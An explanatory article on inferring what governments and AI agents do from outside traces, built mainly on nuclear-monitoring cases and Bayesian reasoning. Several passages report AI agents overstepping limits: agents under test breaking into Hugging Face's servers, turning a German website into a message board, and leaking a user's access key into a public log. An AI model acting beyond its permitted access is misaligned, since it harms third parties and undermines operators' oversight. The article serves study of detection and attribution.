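# Detecting what states and AI agents do from external traces alone

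## What it means to detect an actor from outside

Detecting an actor from outside means working out what a government, company or AI system is doing from signs that other people can observe, without its permission and without seeing its records. Governments developed most of the methods to watch each other's weapons programmes, and journalists, research groups and hobbyists have since adopted many of them. In 2026 some volunteers began applying similar methods to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take a series of actions, such as browsing, running code or making payments, with little human direction.

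On 28 April 1986, Swedish scientists detected a Soviet reactor accident from its fallout, hours before Moscow admitted it. That morning, radiation alarms went off at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear power plant as employees were leaving. They had just crossed open ground, and instruments in the reactor buildings and on the stacks showed nothing abnormal. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast also found raised radiation levels, as did laboratories in Finland and Denmark. Shortly after noon, the National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of air samplers built to check on nuclear test bans, examined a filter from its Stockholm station. The proportions of different radioactive substances on the filter showed that a reactor accident had happened somewhere, and weather data showed that the air had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about one o'clock, according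 to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986), the scientists had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five candidate sites in the Soviet Union, including Chernobyl. Time reported that Soviet officials maintained for six hours that nothing had gone wrong. At nine that evening, a newscaster on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement admitting the accident.

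The gate alarm and the substances on the filter are external traces, signs of an activity that someone can collect without the actor's cooperation or access to its internal records. The actor is the state, organisation or AI agent whose conduct is in question, here the Soviet state. The gate alarm alone proved little, because a leak at Forsmark would also have set it off. The mix on the filter was much better evidence because it was close to a signature, which is a trace or set of traces that one activity produces much more often than its innocent alternatives do. Whether a trace counts as a signature depends on which alternatives are still possible. The Swedes thought there was a remote chance that a satellite carrying a reactor had fallen back to Earth, and that afternoon air force jets took samples at heights of up to 12 kilometres, partly to rule this out.

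Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an observed activity. By one o'clock, the Swedes had only half completed it. They had traced the air back to the Soviet Union, so they knew which government to ask, but five plants were still on the list.

### Why hidden activity leaves traces

Even if an actor locks up its files and forbids visits, its activity still consumes resources, gives off byproducts and alters its surroundings. Outsiders can look for signs of each.

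Inputs are the money, materials, energy and people that an activity needs. Most come from others, and suppliers, shippers and power companies keep records that the actor doesn't control. The Soviet atomic bomb project, for instance, needed distilled metallic calcium to separate uranium metal from its ore, and factories in the Soviet zone of Germany produced it. In the late 1940s the CIA's clandestine officers obtained significant detail about that production, as Burr (2009) recounts in a collection of declassified documents, but the agency's estimators failed to consider it. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, and three days before President Truman announced it, they were still giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

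By-products are what an activity gives off whether or not anyone wants it to, such as heat, gases, vibration and radio signals or, for software, messages and requests to other people's machines. An actor can sometimes suppress them with effort, but not all of them. A data centre, for example, turns nearly all the electricity its chips draw into heat, which it has to release somewhere. The Soviet test of 29 August 1949 threw radioactive debris into the atmosphere, and five days later a US weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska caught some of it on special filters. The Soviet government had wanted to keep the test secret and, Burr writes, did not know that the United States had a surveillance system for such signs. This was the system's 112th alert, and earthquakes and other natural events had caused the previous 111. The American scientists therefore sent up more flights, had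 two laboratories analyse the debris separately and consulted the British before they told the president that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

Effects are the changes an activity makes that others can see. They are hard to hide because they are often the purpose of the activity. A country that wants missiles in silos, for example, has to dig the silos. In 2021, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, found more than 100 suspected missile silos under construction in western China. Theo Milonopoulos and Erik Lin-Greenberg point out in Good Authority that the researchers used images from Planet, a commercial satellite company, and needed no security clearance.

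AI agents leave traces of the same kinds, mostly on other people's computers. When an agent asks a website for a page, the site normally records the request, its time and its source address in a server log. Usually only the site's owner can read that log, but Vanderbilt University had a public statistics page. Fortune (2026) reported that the page showed agents requesting a single campus news address tens of thousands of times. The agents had also written their queries for FBI crime data into the log, along with one user's access key, so a by-product of their activity exposed one of its inputs.

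| Kind of trace | State | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Distilled metallic calcium from the Soviet zone of Germany, for making uranium metal | A user's access key, which agents wrote into a public log with their queries for FBI crime data |
| By-product | Radioactive debris from the 1949 Soviet test, on a weather plane's filters | Tens of thousands of requests for one address, on a university's public statistics page |
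| Effect | More than 100 suspected missile silos in western China, in commercial images | Close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July 2026 |

Traces of an activity's inputs tend to appear before traces of its results. The calcium was being made before there was a bomb to test, while the debris could only confirm a test after it happened. But an early trace usually has more innocent explanations, since other buyers want calcium too. Some activities also leave few traces of any kind. An agent that never leaves its operator's own network gives outsiders almost nothing to examine beyond the buildings, chips and electricity it runs on.

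### How outside detection differs from inspection, audit and self-monitoring

Inspectors enter a site with its owner's consent. Under New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, each side inspected the other's declared facilities up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year, according to the European Leadership Network. Satellites can replace some of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes an arms control agreement that would rely on them, and argues that they can already count missile silos, mobile launchers at their bases, submarines in port and heavy bombers on airfields. But to show whether a silo contains a missile, its owner would have to open the door while a satellite passed overhead. Even if a country laid out a missile's warhead-carrying vehicles for the cameras, observers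 could count them but not tell which were nuclear and which were decoys. The plan would therefore need a good deal of cooperation from the countries under observation, and some uncertainty would remain, as the paper acknowledges.

Auditors also work by consent, but they examine records and systems more than places. After its agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026).

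A company's own monitoring can give earlier and more detailed warning than either, but everyone else depends on the company to act on the warning and tell them about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security tool that alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents under test. The staff on call decided the test could continue, and the break-in began two weeks later. Nobody outside OpenAI could have raised the alarm in June, because the evidence was still on the company's internal systems.

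Often no outsider has such access. Sometimes no agreement provides for it. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so the United States now has to rely mainly on satellites and other remote sensors, which give less confidence than on-site inspection, according to *After New START* (2026). In other cases an agreement exists, but there is too little trust to carry it out. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, the United States and Russia halted New START inspections during the pandemic, Russia rebuffed American attempts to restart them in the second half of 2022, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. The treaty therefore remained in force for its last years without on-site inspections.

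With AI agents, it is also possible that the operator, the company or person that runs the agent, has not noticed what it did or has not disclosed it. OpenAI had known for weeks that its agents had turned a German website into a message board when Seetharaman and Satter made this public in September 2026 in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

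### From spy planes to open-source groups

Aerial photography came before satellites, and it put pilots at risk. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration relied on spy planes for information about Soviet missiles, and the danger of flying over Cuba limited how often they went. Reconnaissance satellites, which came into use in 1960, removed that danger. Their pictures were highly classified, and government leaders decided whether to release them to the public.

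In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the two superpowers agreed to tolerate being watched. It was the first arms control agreement to use the term "national technical means", which Krepon (2010), in *National Blindness & National Technical Means*, calls a polite way of saying "spy satellites". The term covers a state's own remote sensors, including seismometers as well as satellites, when the state uses them to check what other states do. According to Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues, in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* (2019), the parties deliberately left the term undefined, which gave them some flexibility over the methods they could use.

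Article XII of the treaty committed each side to use these means in keeping with international law, not to interfere with the other side's, and not to use "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede them. The companion agreement on offensive missiles, reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), contains the same three undertakings. Neither agreement required the two sides to change their current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices, so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so. The undertakings were still a substantial concession for two governments that treated most military facts as secrets, and they made observation from outside partly dependent on consent.

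Later treaties, including New START, repeated the ban on interference. While the Senate was debating New START, Krepon warned that without it the ban would depend on a 1974 test-limitation treaty, which either side could leave at five-year intervals, and on two other treaties that Moscow might abandon. New START's ban lapsed with the treaty in 2026, as the European Leadership Network notes, so the satellites now have less legal protection than before.

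Meanwhile, people without access to secret sensors were learning to do similar work. Open-source intelligence is the analysis of material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial images, permits and public logs. Governments practised it early. The BBC was monitoring foreign radio broadcasts by 1939, and an American service was doing the same by 1941. *Citizen Monitoring and the Entrenchment of the Nuclear Order* (Al-Sayed, 2024) traces the civilian version to people such as William Arkin, a US Army veteran who from 1978 pieced together the locations of secret American nuclear weapons sites from obscure reports, congressional testimony and his own impressions from driving past them. From 1987 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, regularly published estimates of the world's nuclear stockpiles.

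Satellite images took longer to reach the public. The American Landsat and French SPOT satellites provided some, and ABC News used SPOT images to confirm the Chernobyl meltdown, but there were few such satellites and non-experts found their images hard to use. Private companies began launching their own satellites in the 1990s, and in 2001 a commercial one called QuickBird began supplying images that showed details smaller than a metre. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was still securing access to the Natanz site in Iran in 2002 when the Institute for Science and International Security, a private American group, published QuickBird images of the site with an analysis pointing to uranium enrichment.

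Groups such as 38 North, which studies North Korea, and Bellingcat now do this routinely. Ulrich and colleagues warn that many work on tight budgets, that an analyst without the right training can misread an image, and that a published mistake damages everyone who relied on it. They also distinguish monitoring, which is gathering relevant information, from verification, which is the policy judgement of whether a state has kept its commitments, and they leave verification to governments. That division is fair for treaties, but it leaves out publishing, which private groups do better. Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg think US Strategic Command probably knew about the Chinese silos long before 2021, but it came close to confirming them only after the think tanks had reported them, when it could do so without exposing its own sources.

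The people who have followed AI agents across the web in 2026 are a newer and more loosely organized set of volunteers. Fortune (2026) reported that one group, the Nightingale collective, documented the agents on the German website. The volunteers work from web pages and public logs, and they have no treaty to support them and no inspectorate to report findings to.

### The agent and its operator

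A missile silo does only what its owner has arranged, but an AI agent picks many of its own steps. An outside observer of an agent therefore has two possible hidden actors to consider, the agent and its operator, and may have plenty of evidence about one and hardly any about the other. In Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers could read what the agents had posted, but the journalists could only describe the agents as "believed to be OpenAI's".

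Identifying the model used in an attack doesn't establish who operated it. When Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* on 16 July 2026, it could tell from its own records that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but not which model had powered the system. It considered both a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In either case, the operator could have had no connection to the firm that built the model.

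OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not discover its probable connection to the intrusion until 20 July. If someone had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its agents were responsible, it could have said no in good faith and been wrong. An operator's denial is therefore weak evidence about what its agents did, unless the operator has already checked. Proof that an agent belongs to a company also does not prove that the company wanted the act. OpenAI describes the break-in as an unintended by-product of models trying to pass a cybersecurity test, and an outsider could not have determined from Hugging Face's account whether anyone had ordered it.

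## Deciding what to look for and how much a trace proves

An investigator who starts from a suspicious trace and looks for more like it will usually find some, because most traces fit more than one explanation. It is safer to state the suspicion precisely, list the innocent explanations, work out what traces the suspected activity and each alternative would leave, and look first for those that differ.

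### Turning a suspicion into a search

A suspicion has to be specific enough that evidence could count against it. In 2013 an Iranian opposition movement claimed to have found a "secret nuclear facility" but, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) pointed out, didn't say what nuclear purpose the site served. A reactor needs a lot of cooling, a uranium enrichment plant needs a dependable electricity supply, and a small laboratory may need neither, so almost nothing outsiders saw there could have counted against the claim. A testable claim specifies the activity, the place, the dates and the rough scale.

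Alternative explanations for a trace can be hard to think of. In January 2021 a satellite photographed a covering over an excavated area close to Sanjarian. The covering and the cars nearby were there for a film shoot, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?*, but analysts took the covering for concealment. Few people would think of a film crew when listing alternatives to a weapons programme, and Iran's record of deception about the site made the sinister explanation come to mind first.

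The investigator then asks what traces to expect if each explanation on the list were true. A trace expected under all of them doesn't help to choose between them, however alarming it looks. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis gives an example in *Overview*. In 1998 American satellite images showed a large underground site under construction near Kumchang-ri in North Korea. The unit building it had also built the tunnels at Yongbyon, the country's nuclear research centre, and some analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that the site might be a secret reactor and reprocessing plant. Someone leaked this to the New York Times before the intelligence agencies had reached a judgement, and the United States negotiated for months to get access. Inspectors found that the site was unsuitable for either purpose. The unit could dig tunnels for other customers too, so its presence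 was weak evidence of a reactor.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known version of this procedure is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer (1999) set out for CIA analysts in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides it into eight steps. The analyst lists the possible explanations, preferably with a group, then lists the evidence, including assumptions and the absence of things that should be there. The analyst then draws a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item fits each explanation, working one item at a time, and removes the items that fit them all. Heuer compares such items to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness it is.

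Next, the analyst works down the columns and tries to disprove each explanation. The one with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely. The analyst then rechecks the few items the result depends on, reports how likely each explanation is, and names future events that would show the conclusion is wrong. Heuer warns against dropping an explanation just because nothing supports it yet. His example is deception, which leaves little evidence when it is well planned.

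Heuer's work is still widely influential (Niemoczynski, 2025, *Applying Epistemology to Analysis*), but experiments have not shown that his method makes analysts more accurate. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts either to learn and use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts estimated how likely it was that a detained person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, given the tribes' sizes and 12 clues such as age and language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimates of those using the method were off by 0.26 on average, against 0.21 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Random numbers would have been off by 0.33. But the analysts using the method were much better at telling which clues were useful. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the clues'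 actual value, compared with 0.17 in the other group.

Mandel and colleagues blame the scoring for part of the failure. The method counts evidence against an explanation and ignores evidence for it, so an explanation with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against loses to one with almost no evidence for or against it. The method also does not require analysts to consider the base rate, which is how common the suspected activity is among all the cases under examination, before anyone looks at a trace. The users may also be responsible for some of the failure. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined the written work of the same 50 analysts and found that the trained ones had not followed all the steps.

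Overlapping evidence also causes trouble. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, found that neither Heuer's method nor a step-by-step use of Bayes' theorem helped people handle it. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, report that users of Heuer's method tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent, and did so even more when the experimenters made the overlap obvious. In their own experiment, with 227 participants, the method did not make people's probability estimates any more consistent.

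In the newest experiment, reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) told 159 mock expert witnesses that the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Using analysis of competing hypotheses had no significant effect on how credible they found a witness statement or on which evidence they stressed. But the comparison group followed standard German practice, which already requires experts to consider alternatives, so the experiment tested only what the method's extra structure adds.

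All these experiments gave people the case material, so they provide little evidence on whether the method helps an investigator think of a film crew or decide which satellite image to buy. The large gain in judging clues suggests that the grid is useful for planning a search, but its count of inconsistencies is a poor substitute for calculating probabilities in the final estimate. Averaging also helps. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaged them across all 50 analysts, the error fell by 61%.

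### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a trace should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after seeing the trace = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the trace is if the suspicion is true than if it is false. A trace with a ratio of 1, like the fever in Heuer's example, doesn't help decide whether the suspicion is true. A signature has a high ratio.

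Suppose that 5 of 10,000 candidate sites contain a hidden plant and that investigators survey all 10,000 for unusual heat. The survey flags 95% of the real plants. It also wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sites, and these are false positives. A heat flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 95. Before the survey, the odds that a site contained a plant were 5 to 9,995, or 1 to 1,999. Multiplying by 95 gives odds of 95 to 1,999, or about 1 to 21, so under 5% of the flagged sites contain a plant. The share is this low because there are so many innocent sites that the survey flags about 100 of them, along with fewer than five real plants.

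The investigators then check the flagged sites for heavy power lines. This test picks out 90% of real plants and 2% of innocent sites, a likelihood ratio of 45. If its errors are independent of the heat survey's, the two likelihood ratios multiply, and the odds that a site picked out by both tests is a real plant become 4,275 to 1,999, a probability of about 68%.

But independence is hard to believe here. An aluminium smelter gives off a lot of heat and needs a heavy power line, so both checks would flag it for the same reason. If half of the innocent sites with a heat flag are smelters and similar factories, the power-line check wrongly flags 50% of the innocent sites that reach it, even if its error rate across all innocent sites is still 2%. Its likelihood ratio at this stage is 90 ÷ 50, or 1.8, and the share of real plants among the remaining sites is about 8%.

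| Stage | Real plants remaining (average) | Innocent sites remaining (average) | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
| After the heat survey | 4.75 | 100 | 4.5% |
| After the power-line check, with independent errors | 4.3 | 2 | 68% |
| After the power-line check, if half the innocent sites with a heat flag also have heavy power lines | 4.3 | 50 | 8% |

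A better follow-up test would distinguish the hidden plant from a smelter, for example by searching trade records for a material that only the plant needs.

When real cases are this rare, cutting false positives helps far more than catching a few more real ones. If the heat survey caught every real plant, the share of real plants among its flagged sites would rise only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of innocent sites instead of 1% would raise that share to 32%.

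Investigators seldom know these rates. The Americans who detected the first Soviet nuclear test were unusual in having 111 earlier false alarms to go on. Most people have to guess, and it is sensible to try a range of guesses and check whether the conclusion changes. The starting odds also depend on how a site came to investigators' attention. A site named by an informant has higher odds than one picked at random from 10,000, and how much higher depends on how often that informant has been right.

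### Repeated looks and missing traces

A test with a small chance of success can be worth repeating. If each monthly look has a 10% chance of catching an activity, the chance of missing it for a whole year is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so the chance of catching it at least once is about 72%.

That holds only if the looks are independent. Looks obstructed by passing clouds are nearly independent, because a cloudy day in March has little to do with one in April, but a permanent roof blocks every look. Suppose the monthly chance is 10% because one site in ten does its work in the open and the other nine do it indoors. Twelve looks will then reveal the same one site in ten as a single look. False positives also add up. An innocent site with a 1% chance of a false alarm at each independent look has an 11% chance of at least one over the year.

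Bayes' rule also applies when a search finds nothing. The likelihood ratio is then the chance of finding nothing if the suspicion is true, divided by the chance of finding nothing if it is false. For the heat survey, that is 5% ÷ 99%, so the absence of a heat flag cuts the odds that a site holds a plant by a factor of about 20. For one monthly look with a 10% chance of success, the ratio is about 0.9, which barely changes the odds. If twelve independent looks all find nothing, the ratio falls to 0.28, assuming innocent sites never cause false alarms. Someone who initially thought the suspicion was 50% likely should then lower that to 22%.

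A missing trace is strong evidence only if the search would probably have found a trace if there were one. Heuer's chapter lists four reasons an expected sign might not appear: the event has not happened, the sign is not normally observable, the actor is concealing it, or nobody has looked. Only the first counts against the suspicion, so an investigator has to show that the others are unlikely before relying on the sign's absence. One way is to check that the same search finds the sign in a known case.

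### The Matiran claim

A claim about a building in the suburbs of Tehran is a real example. On 24 February 2015, while Iran was negotiating limits on its nuclear programme with six major powers, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, held a news conference in Washington. Lee (2015) reported in *Kerry defends Iran negotiations before Congress* that the group alleged Iran was secretly doing nuclear research and enriching some uranium in four tunnels under the building, which companies had built between 2004 and 2008. The group is closely tied to the movement behind the vague claim of 2013, but this time it gave a place, dates and an activity.

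The source had exposed the Natanz site in 2002, but nobody had substantiated its 2010 claim about a site at Qazvin. An allegation from such a source is more likely to be true than the same allegation about a building picked at random, but it is far from certain. In the first official response, Secretary of State John Kerry said that the United States was "well aware of" the facility and had it on a list, according to The Washington Times (2015). His statement confirmed that the facility existed but did not confirm what was in its basement.

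The occupant was Matiran, a company that makes passports and identity cards (Defense One's *Today, Everyone’s a Nuclear Spy* spells it "Maritan"). Lewis and colleagues found its employees on LinkedIn and its representatives at trade conferences. This helped locate the site but did not show which explanation was right, because the group had always said that a real document business sat on top of the tunnels. The analysts needed traces that an enrichment plant would leave and a document factory would not.

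Construction was the best of these. Builders normally make a large underground hall by digging a pit, putting up the structure and covering it with earth, as Iran did at Natanz. A pit of that size is hard to hide while it is open. Lewis notes in *Commercial Satellite Imagery* that the alternative, tunnelling sideways into a mountain, was not possible on Matiran's flat site. Google Earth had 30 images of the site, seven of them from the years of the alleged construction, and none showed any digging.

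The images also showed no ventilation structures or electrical substation. Both are visible at Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant near Qom, so this kind of search had worked on a known case. Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*, added a check for hidden vents. Warm air from an underground plant would melt the snow above it, and winter images showed no bare patches where the halls were supposed to be. He also found no high-voltage lines running to the site.

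One of Baxter's arguments is much weaker. He saw no motor vehicles on the grounds in more than a dozen images taken over ten years, and he thought this odd for a plant that would need deliveries of uranium gas. But a satellite image shows a single moment and will almost always miss a lorry that stays for an hour. The images missed the cars that brought visitors to the site, so they could have missed lorries as well.

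The evidence that the pit, vents and substation were missing came entirely from overhead images, so a single mistake, such as looking at the wrong building, could explain all three absences. A different kind of evidence was therefore more useful than another image. Lewis, in *Computer Aided Modeling*, compared the group's description of four narrow halls with computer models of known enrichment plants and found too little room for the equipment that has to surround the centrifuges. This finding counts more against the layout the group described than against other possible layouts.

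Evidence also came from a European who had visited Matiran on business, recorded his route on his phone and uploaded it to OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-built map. Lewis reports in *Civil Data* that the timestamps showed the visitor driving straight in without long stops at checkpoints, although the group had said that the site lay in a restricted military zone. When Lewis's team contacted him, he confirmed that the site made identity documents and had a steady stream of foreign visitors. He could not have seen a hidden basement, but a government with a secret enrichment plant there would have had good reason to keep him away.

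The group had shown a photograph of a lead-lined door, supposedly from the tunnels, but analysts found the photograph on the website of a company that makes vault doors. Baxter points out that an enrichment plant would not need a lead-lined door, since a couple of sheets of paper stop the alpha radiation that uranium gives off.

All this makes a strong case against an enrichment plant and a weaker one against a small laboratory, which would need less air and power. David Albright, president of the Institute for Science and International Security, made a better argument against a laboratory. He told the Associated Press that paying to dig made no sense when Iran could do such research undetected in an ordinary warehouse. Lewis concludes only that the site "probably does not house" a secret centrifuge facility, which is about as much as the evidence supports. The evidence also does not show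 whether Iran had a secret plant elsewhere.

Lewis gives open-source work part of the credit for sparing Washington another Kumchang-ri. It is somewhat unclear how much his own column contributed, because it was still forthcoming in March, and the State Department had cast doubt on the claim by 26 February, according to a USA Today story listed in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Daily News* (2015).

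### Four questions of attribution

At Matiran, everyone agreed which government would be responsible if the claim was true. With AI agents, responsibility is often the hardest part to establish. It depends on whether the activity is automated, whether an AI agent is behind it, who operates the agent, and whether the operator intended what happened. Each of these questions needs its own evidence, because a trace that settles one may have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the next.

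Volume and speed are often enough to show automation. People are very unlikely to have typed all the requests on Vanderbilt's statistics page. But a ten-line script can send just as many, so volume does not distinguish an AI agent from an ordinary program. To tell them apart, an investigator needs evidence of behaviour that a fixed script would rarely produce, such as trying a new approach after an unexpected error or writing a message that fits the situation. People do these things too, so the investigator also needs the evidence of automation.

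Neither kind of evidence identifies the operator. Thousands of customers may run agents on the same commercial model, so anything they share cannot single one out. It can help to find something tied to a particular customer, such as an account, a payment or an access key, provided nobody has stolen or planted it.

Intention is usually the hardest to judge from outside, because the best evidence is the operator's instructions to the agent, which are internal. An outsider can ask whether the operator stood to gain and whether the activity continued after someone told the operator about it. Both kinds of evidence are indirect, so an outsider who correctly traced the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI might still have taken it for a deliberate attack.

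Doubts about each answer carry over to the next. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure that some activity is automated. If it is, she is 80% sure that an AI agent is behind it. If an agent is behind it, she is 70% sure that a certain company runs the agent, and if the company does, she is 50% sure that it intended the result. The chance that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 27%. She could publish the finding of automation with confidence, but an accusation that the company intended the result would probably be wrong.

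## Reading satellite images and physical emissions

Satellite images provided much of the evidence against the Matiran claim because analysts knew the site's location and what an underground enrichment plant looks like from above. Finding a site that nobody has identified is harder, because analysts need a pattern to search for and a sensor that can detect it across thousands of square kilometres.

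### What each sensor shows

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) reports that the best images most researchers could afford around 2010 had a resolution of close to a metre, enough to spot an aircraft on a runway but not to tell its type. Several companies now sell images at 25 centimetres or better, in which people are visible.

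Sharp images cover little ground, typically about 78 square kilometres in 2021. Planet's Dove satellites photograph most of the world's land nearly every day, but at a coarser resolution of about 3 metres. Analysts often look for changes in the coarse images and then order a sharp one of the spot. Benito calls this routine "tip and cue" in *How Analysts Uncover Covert Nuclear Facilities with Planet Data*.

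Radar satellites send out their own pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. A small antenna alone would give a blurred picture, so the satellite combines echoes from many points along its path to get the sharpness of a much longer antenna. If it later returns on the same path, an analyst can compare the two sets of echoes to find ground that has moved slightly. Korda gives the example of a road into a facility. An ordinary photograph shows only that the road exists, but the radar comparison shows that its surface was disturbed between the two dates, perhaps by heavy vehicles or construction.

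Thermal sensors on government satellites that provide free images have pixels 100 metres or more across, so they can detect a fire but tend to merge a warm building with its neighbours. Heat can also leave signs in ordinary photographs, such as the melted snow that analysts looked for at Matiran. In October 2023, what looked like steam over a cooling tower suggested that a new Chinese reactor at Xiapu had started up. According to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), a panel of independent experts later reported that the reactor had been running at low power since mid-2023.

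| Sensor | Good for finding | Resolution | Time between images | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-area optical | New roads, buildings and cleared ground | 3 to 10 m | 1 to 5 days | Too coarse to identify most objects |
| High-resolution optical | The shape and size of structures and vehicles | 25 to 50 cm | Usually taken to order | Small area; blocked by cloud and roofs |
| Radar | Metal structures and disturbed ground, day or night | 50 cm or better | Usually taken to order | Hard to interpret without training |
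| Thermal, on free satellites | Fires and large sources of heat | 100 to 375 m | Hours to 16 days | Merges neighbouring buildings |

Analysts follow much the same steps whatever the sensor. They study a site whose purpose is known, search for the same features elsewhere, compare images from different dates to see how the new site developed, and check the result with another sensor or a different kind of source. Researchers have found detention camps in Xinjiang and data centres under construction this way. The best-documented example is the search that uncovered China's missile silo fields.

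### From a television programme to three silo fields

In July 2021, the Federation of American Scientists reported more than 100 suspected silos, which made up the second of three fields. The search that led to them began with a programme on the Chinese state television channel CCTV-7 that showed DF-26 missile launchers driving along highways and desert roads. A state newspaper gave the exercise's location only as the plateau and desert areas of north-west China. The Federation's *Chinese DF-26 Missile Launchers Deploy To New Missile Training Area* (2019) describes how Hans Kristensen matched scenes from the programme with satellite images and placed the launchers on a highway near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. He found a training area around it that nobody had described publicly, with more than 100 launch pads.

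Later that year he found what appeared to be a new kind of silo there. Builders had put a roof over it soon after work began in June 2018 and removed it in May 2019. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Missile Silo And DF-41 Launchers Seen In Chinese Nuclear Missile Training* compares the silo with those at Wuzhai, a known Chinese test site. The Jilantai silo was 5 to 6 metres across, compared with 8 to 9 metres at Wuzhai, and lacked the large exhaust vents that protect a liquid-fuelled missile from launch heat. Both differences suggested a slimmer, solid-fuelled missile.

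By early 2021 Kristensen had counted 16 silos at Jilantai. Google Earth's pictures of the area were mostly from 2013 and 2014, and sharp commercial images were too expensive to use for searching. He therefore looked for new structures in free European satellite images, updated every five days, and bought sharp images only of the places that had changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *China’s Expanding Missile Training Area* notes that the newest 11 sites, unlike the rest, seemed to be covered by tents or inflated bubbles instead of solid roofs.

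These were air domes of the kind that cover tennis courts in winter. They hid the holes, but they also protected the construction work from the weather. Winter temperatures near Jilantai can fall below −25°C, at which fresh concrete can freeze and crack, and the area has sandstorms. But a white dome of more than 4,000 square metres in an empty desert is far easier to find from above than a hole 6 metres wide.

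Decker Eveleth, a former fellow at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, spent weeks going through Planet's images and found the same domes near Yumen, in Gansu province. Lewis and Eveleth (2021), in *Chinese ICBM Silos*, count 120 sites there, each about 3 kilometres from its nearest neighbour. Some older images showed circular pits before the domes went up. Trenches, probably for cables, ran from groups of ten sites to buried structures that could be launch control centres. Lewis and Eveleth put the area of the field at about 700 square miles. Covering it once in sharp detail would have taken at least 24 images, and until Eveleth found the field, nobody outside government knew where to take them. They first said that construction began after February 2021, but a second look at the older images showed work from March 2020.

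The Washington Post published the finding on 30 June. Two more fields were revealed in the next six weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*.

| Field | Who made it public | When | Apparent start of work | Silos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen, Gansu | Eveleth and Lewis | 30 June 2021 | March 2020 | 120 |
| Hami, Xinjiang | Korda and Kristensen | 26 July 2021 | February or March 2021 | 110 |
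| Yulin, near Ordos, Inner Mongolia | China Aerospace Studies Institute, part of the US Air Force | 12 August 2021 | April or May 2021 | 90 |

The last of these counts took time to establish. Kristensen and Korda (2021) could see only about 40 silos near Ordos that September and warned that the field might grow.

China's state-owned Global Times reported that some people in China thought the sites might be foundations for wind turbines, according to Arise News' *China building second nuclear missiles base, analysts say*. This deserved checking, because wind farms in the same deserts are also built in regular grids. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction* describes a wind farm site with a similar pattern, but its structures were much closer together, and sharper images showed that they were much smaller and of a different kind.

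Domes alone were only moderate evidence of silos, since anyone pouring concrete in the cold might want one. The link to Jilantai strengthened the evidence, as did researchers' failure to find any other group of domes on this scale in China. A radar satellite also imaged one of the Yumen domes in July 2021. Its pulses passed through the fabric, and analysts could make out an airlock and a good deal of activity in the middle, where the silo would be, but little else. The best evidence came when the builders took the domes down. By late 2021 they had uncovered more than 40 sites, at least 29 of them at Yumen. The images showed what looked like silo hatches on raised mounds, with roads wide enough for a missile transporter to turn, and a turbine foundation would have none of these features.

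The federation still warned its readers about confirmation bias, which is a risk here because a search for domes finds only silos that have had domes over them. If China had built another field under solid roofs or camouflage nets, which it used in the 1970s and 1980s, the search could easily have missed it.

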